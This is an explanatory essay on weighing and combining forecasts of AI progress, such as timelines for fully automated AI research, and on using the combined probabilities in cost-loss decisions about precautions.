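In the 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a threefold acceleration of AI progress before 2029 a 20% chance, and superforecasters gave it 8%. Equal weights give 14%. Weights of 62% and 38% give 15.4%, and even the 65-to-1 ratio would give only 16.9% after the same discount for distance. (The people in the two studies were also different.)

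In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) see no empirical basis for deciding whether expertise in AI or in forecasting matters more for predicting AI timelines. They cite an analysis of 95 older AI timeline predictions, in which experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'. Moderate weights therefore seem right.

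### Correcting for past underestimates

Forecasters have often underestimated AI, and raising every forecast would have improved accuracy on most of the multi-year questions about language models. In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters predicted a score of 21% on the MATH benchmark for June 2023. Raising that by a fifth, to 25%, would have brought it only slightly closer to the actual score of 69.6%.

The same correction would have had mixed results on the survey for 2025. The next table shows the median forecasts Epoch AI reported, with the correction applied.

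| Question | Median forecast | Raised by 20% | Result | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.32 | 1.13 | Worse |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 105.6% | 80.9% | Worse, and impossible |
| Cybench | 62% | 74.4% | 82% | Better |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72% | 72.6% | Better |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 48% | 40.7% | Worse |
| Annualised revenue | $16 billion | $19.2 billion | $30.4 billion | Better |
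| Public concern | 2% | 2.4% | 0.625% | Worse |

One reason for the difference is that errors in growth rates compound. Suppose something triples every year and a forecaster expects it to double. The forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.5 after one year and by a factor of about 5 after four. A correction learned from four-year forecasts is therefore much too large for a one-year forecast.

Forecasters also learn from their own mistakes. Greenblatt wrote on Redwood Research's blog that he had shortened his timelines partly because "things have gone faster than I expected". A reader who adjusted his new forecast for the same reason would be correcting for the same error twice.

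If a correction seems justified, it should apply to the odds rather than the probability, because doubling a 60% probability would give 120%. Doubling the odds of a 10% forecast raises it to about 18%. A reader who thinks there is only a 30% chance that this correction is needed should end up at about 12.5%. For a date many years away, widening the range is often better than moving the median, because past errors are a more reliable guide to the size of a miss than to its direction.

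### Interests and access

The people who know most about AI progress usually work in the field, which can make their forecasts better informed but less neutral. Cotra works at METR, so she can see in detail where AI agents fail. But evaluators' work seems more important when dangerous abilities seem near, and she works with people who worry about those abilities.

Employees of AI companies know about models nobody else has seen, but their employers can attract investors by promising fast progress. A company that fears regulation may instead play it down. The reader can ask how often the company would make the same announcement if it were wrong. For example, if it would announce fast progress 90% of the time when progress was fast and 60% of the time when it wasn't, the announcement raises the odds of fast progress by a factor of only 1.5.

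Astral Codex Ten mentions that the investment fund of one AI Futures Project member, Vollmer, put money into Anthropic early, and that another member, Larsen, led a policy advocacy group. An investor gains if others come to believe in fast progress, but also has a strong reason to get the forecast right before investing. Short timelines help an advocate argue for urgent action, but many people become advocates because they already expect dangerous AI soon, so the forecast may explain the advocacy. Sceptics have interests too, since someone known for doubting AI would find it embarrassing to change sides.

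People's willingness to publish results that don't suit them is a better reason to trust them than the jobs they have held. METR did this when it reported that early-2025 AI tools slowed programmers down, and the AI Futures Project did it when it moved its forecast to later dates just eight months after publishing *AI 2027*.

Private evidence can improve a forecast, but nobody else can check how. When Greenblatt shortened his timelines, he relied partly on results that METR and Epoch AI had not yet published, and on large software projects of his own that he chose not to identify. Readers can give such a forecast extra weight at first, but should expect the author to publish the evidence eventually. If several forecasters have seen the same unpublished results, as with METR's report on Anthropic, their agreement deserves little more weight than a single forecast.

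A public body with no commercial interest may still depend on AI developers' data. On 30 November 2026, the leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute warned the prime minister that AI could greatly speed up its own development in 2027. Inc. Russia reports that they called their conclusions conjecture and acknowledged that many of the statistics came from the developers' own estimates.

Even reviews of forecasting can share sources with the forecasters. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also treat the move towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and models as a stronger signal because they consider the methods independent. But people who answer surveys or bet in markets can read the models, and Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback on their report.

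### Combining the forecasts

Suppose the reader now has three forecasts for full automation by the end of 2026: Cotra's 10%, and two invented ones of 7% and 1%. The reader gives them weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The simplest method, linear averaging, multiplies each probability by its weight and adds the results:

0.4 × 10% + 0.3 × 7% + 0.3 × 1% = 6.4%

The main alternative averages log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). These are −2.20 for 10%, −2.59 for 7% and −4.60 for 1%:

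0.4 × (−2.20) + 0.3 × (−2.59) + 0.3 × (−4.60) ≈ −3.03

Turning this back into a probability gives about 4.6%.

The log-odds average is lower because the 1% forecast pulls it down more. If the third forecaster had said 0.1% instead, the linear average would fall only from 6.4% to 6.1%, since the two forecasts are less than one percentage point apart. The gap is much larger in log odds, so that average would fall from 4.6% to 2.4%. A forecast of exactly 0% has log odds of minus infinity, so it would make the combined probability zero however likely the other forecasters thought the event was.

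The best way to combine the forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If the third one may have noticed an obstacle that the others missed, averaging log odds makes good use of that knowledge. If the 1% is careless overconfidence, the linear average or the median (7%) is safer. Linear averaging also suits rival models when only one can be right, because each model's weight is then the probability that it is correct. The AI Futures Project faced a similar choice in August, when each author gave weights to three methods of forecasting automated coding.

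*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that averaging the log odds of forecasts has typically beaten averaging the probabilities themselves on real data. However, *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes the view that simple averages are hard to beat by much. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) describes evidence that an average becomes more accurate when the most extreme forecasts are dropped or moved closer to the rest, especially when forecasters disagree widely. It also describes a method that weights people by how much their past forecasts improved the crowd's accuracy and drops anyone who reduced it. That method requires many scored questions per person, and no forecaster has enough of them on automated research.

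Some researchers go further and "extremize" the average, pushing it away from 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* explains that a linear average tends to be underconfident. If ten people each have a different reason to think something likely, the combined evidence is stronger than any one person's.

Extremizing would be risky here, and the plain average is the better choice. Multiplying the average log odds by 1.5 pushes the forecast away from 50%, lowering it from 4.6% to about 1%. But if the forecasters all began from a base rate of 1% and their separate evidence raised it, the adjustment should push the forecast away from 1% instead, which gives about 9.5%. Nobody knows the right starting point for an event that has never happened, and forecasters who have read the same reports don't have much separate evidence to add up.

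AI systems can now supply another forecast cheaply. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, which match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. No one yet knows how quickly the accuracy of AI forecasts falls on less ordinary questions, so, like Cotra's forecasts, they should be trusted less the further a question is from the ordinary.

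### Deciding what to do

A precaution pays, on average, when

probability > cost of the precaution / loss it prevents

Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth as much as the damage it would prevent. Such a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of damage is above 10%.

A hypothetical agency would lose $1 billion if AI research became fully automated this year and the agency had not prepared. Each of its three options would prevent the whole loss. The last two columns give the average gain or loss from each option compared with doing nothing.

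| Cost of the precaution | Worth taking above | If the probability is 2% | If the probability is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | Gains $10 million | Gains $90 million |
| $50 million | 5% | Loses $30 million | Gains $50 million |
| $200 million | 20% | Loses $180 million | Loses $100 million |

The difference between 2% and 10% changes the decision only for the $50 million precaution. An agency considering only the other two options doesn't need to settle whether Cotra is right.

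For the middle option, the method of averaging determines whether the precaution is worth taking. At 6.4% the precaution has an expected gain of $14 million, and at 4.6% it has an expected loss of $4 million. Those amounts are small next to the $1 billion at risk because the two choices are about equally good when the forecast is close to the 5% threshold. The agency should pay for better forecasts only if they might move the probability well above or below 5%.

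The rule depends just as much on the other two numbers. If the $50 million precaution would prevent only half the loss, its threshold doubles to 10%. Forecasting whether a precaution will work is a separate task, and often a harder one. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. AI systems may not help much yet. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?"

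Some precautions are useful whatever happens. If the $50 million pays for technical staff who would do $35 million worth of other work anyway, the real cost is $15 million and the threshold is 1.5%. The agency should then act whether the probability is 2% or 10%. Sarma and colleagues recommend prioritizing investments like this, such as technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems. They distinguish these investments from policies that make sense only on short timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements.

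Very large losses can make the rule too permissive. If automated research might cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the rule justifies a $1 billion precaution at any probability above 0.01%. Sarma and colleagues warn that such reasoning can justify almost any amount of spending. In such cases a better timeline forecast doesn't help, and the debate should be about whether the precaution works and what harm it might do, such as favouring large companies over small ones or discouraging useful research.

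People who can't afford a large loss may reasonably act below the threshold. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) modelled a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, with protection that costs a tenth of the damage. Accepting false alarms on about 8% of the safe days minimised average losses, while accepting them on about 23% was best for limiting losses in an unusually bad month. Full automation happens once, unlike his recurring hazard, so the exact figures don't apply to it, but the reason for extra caution still applies.

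False alarms can also raise the probability at which a warning is worth issuing. Roulston and Smith (2004) found that if people stop obeying warnings after too many false ones, it can be better to wait for a probability above the cost-loss ratio. An agency that declares an emergency every year because the forecast probability is 10% may be ignored when the emergency is real. This is a stronger argument against frequent public alarms than against quiet preparation.

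Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also if it fails when the crucial events come later. One way to satisfy both demands is to take the least demanding precautions now and decide in advance what evidence would justify the more demanding ones. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering longer timelines once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. That threshold needs a precise definition, because different measures of automation can give very different results. According to Inc. Russia, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, but AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of the company's research.
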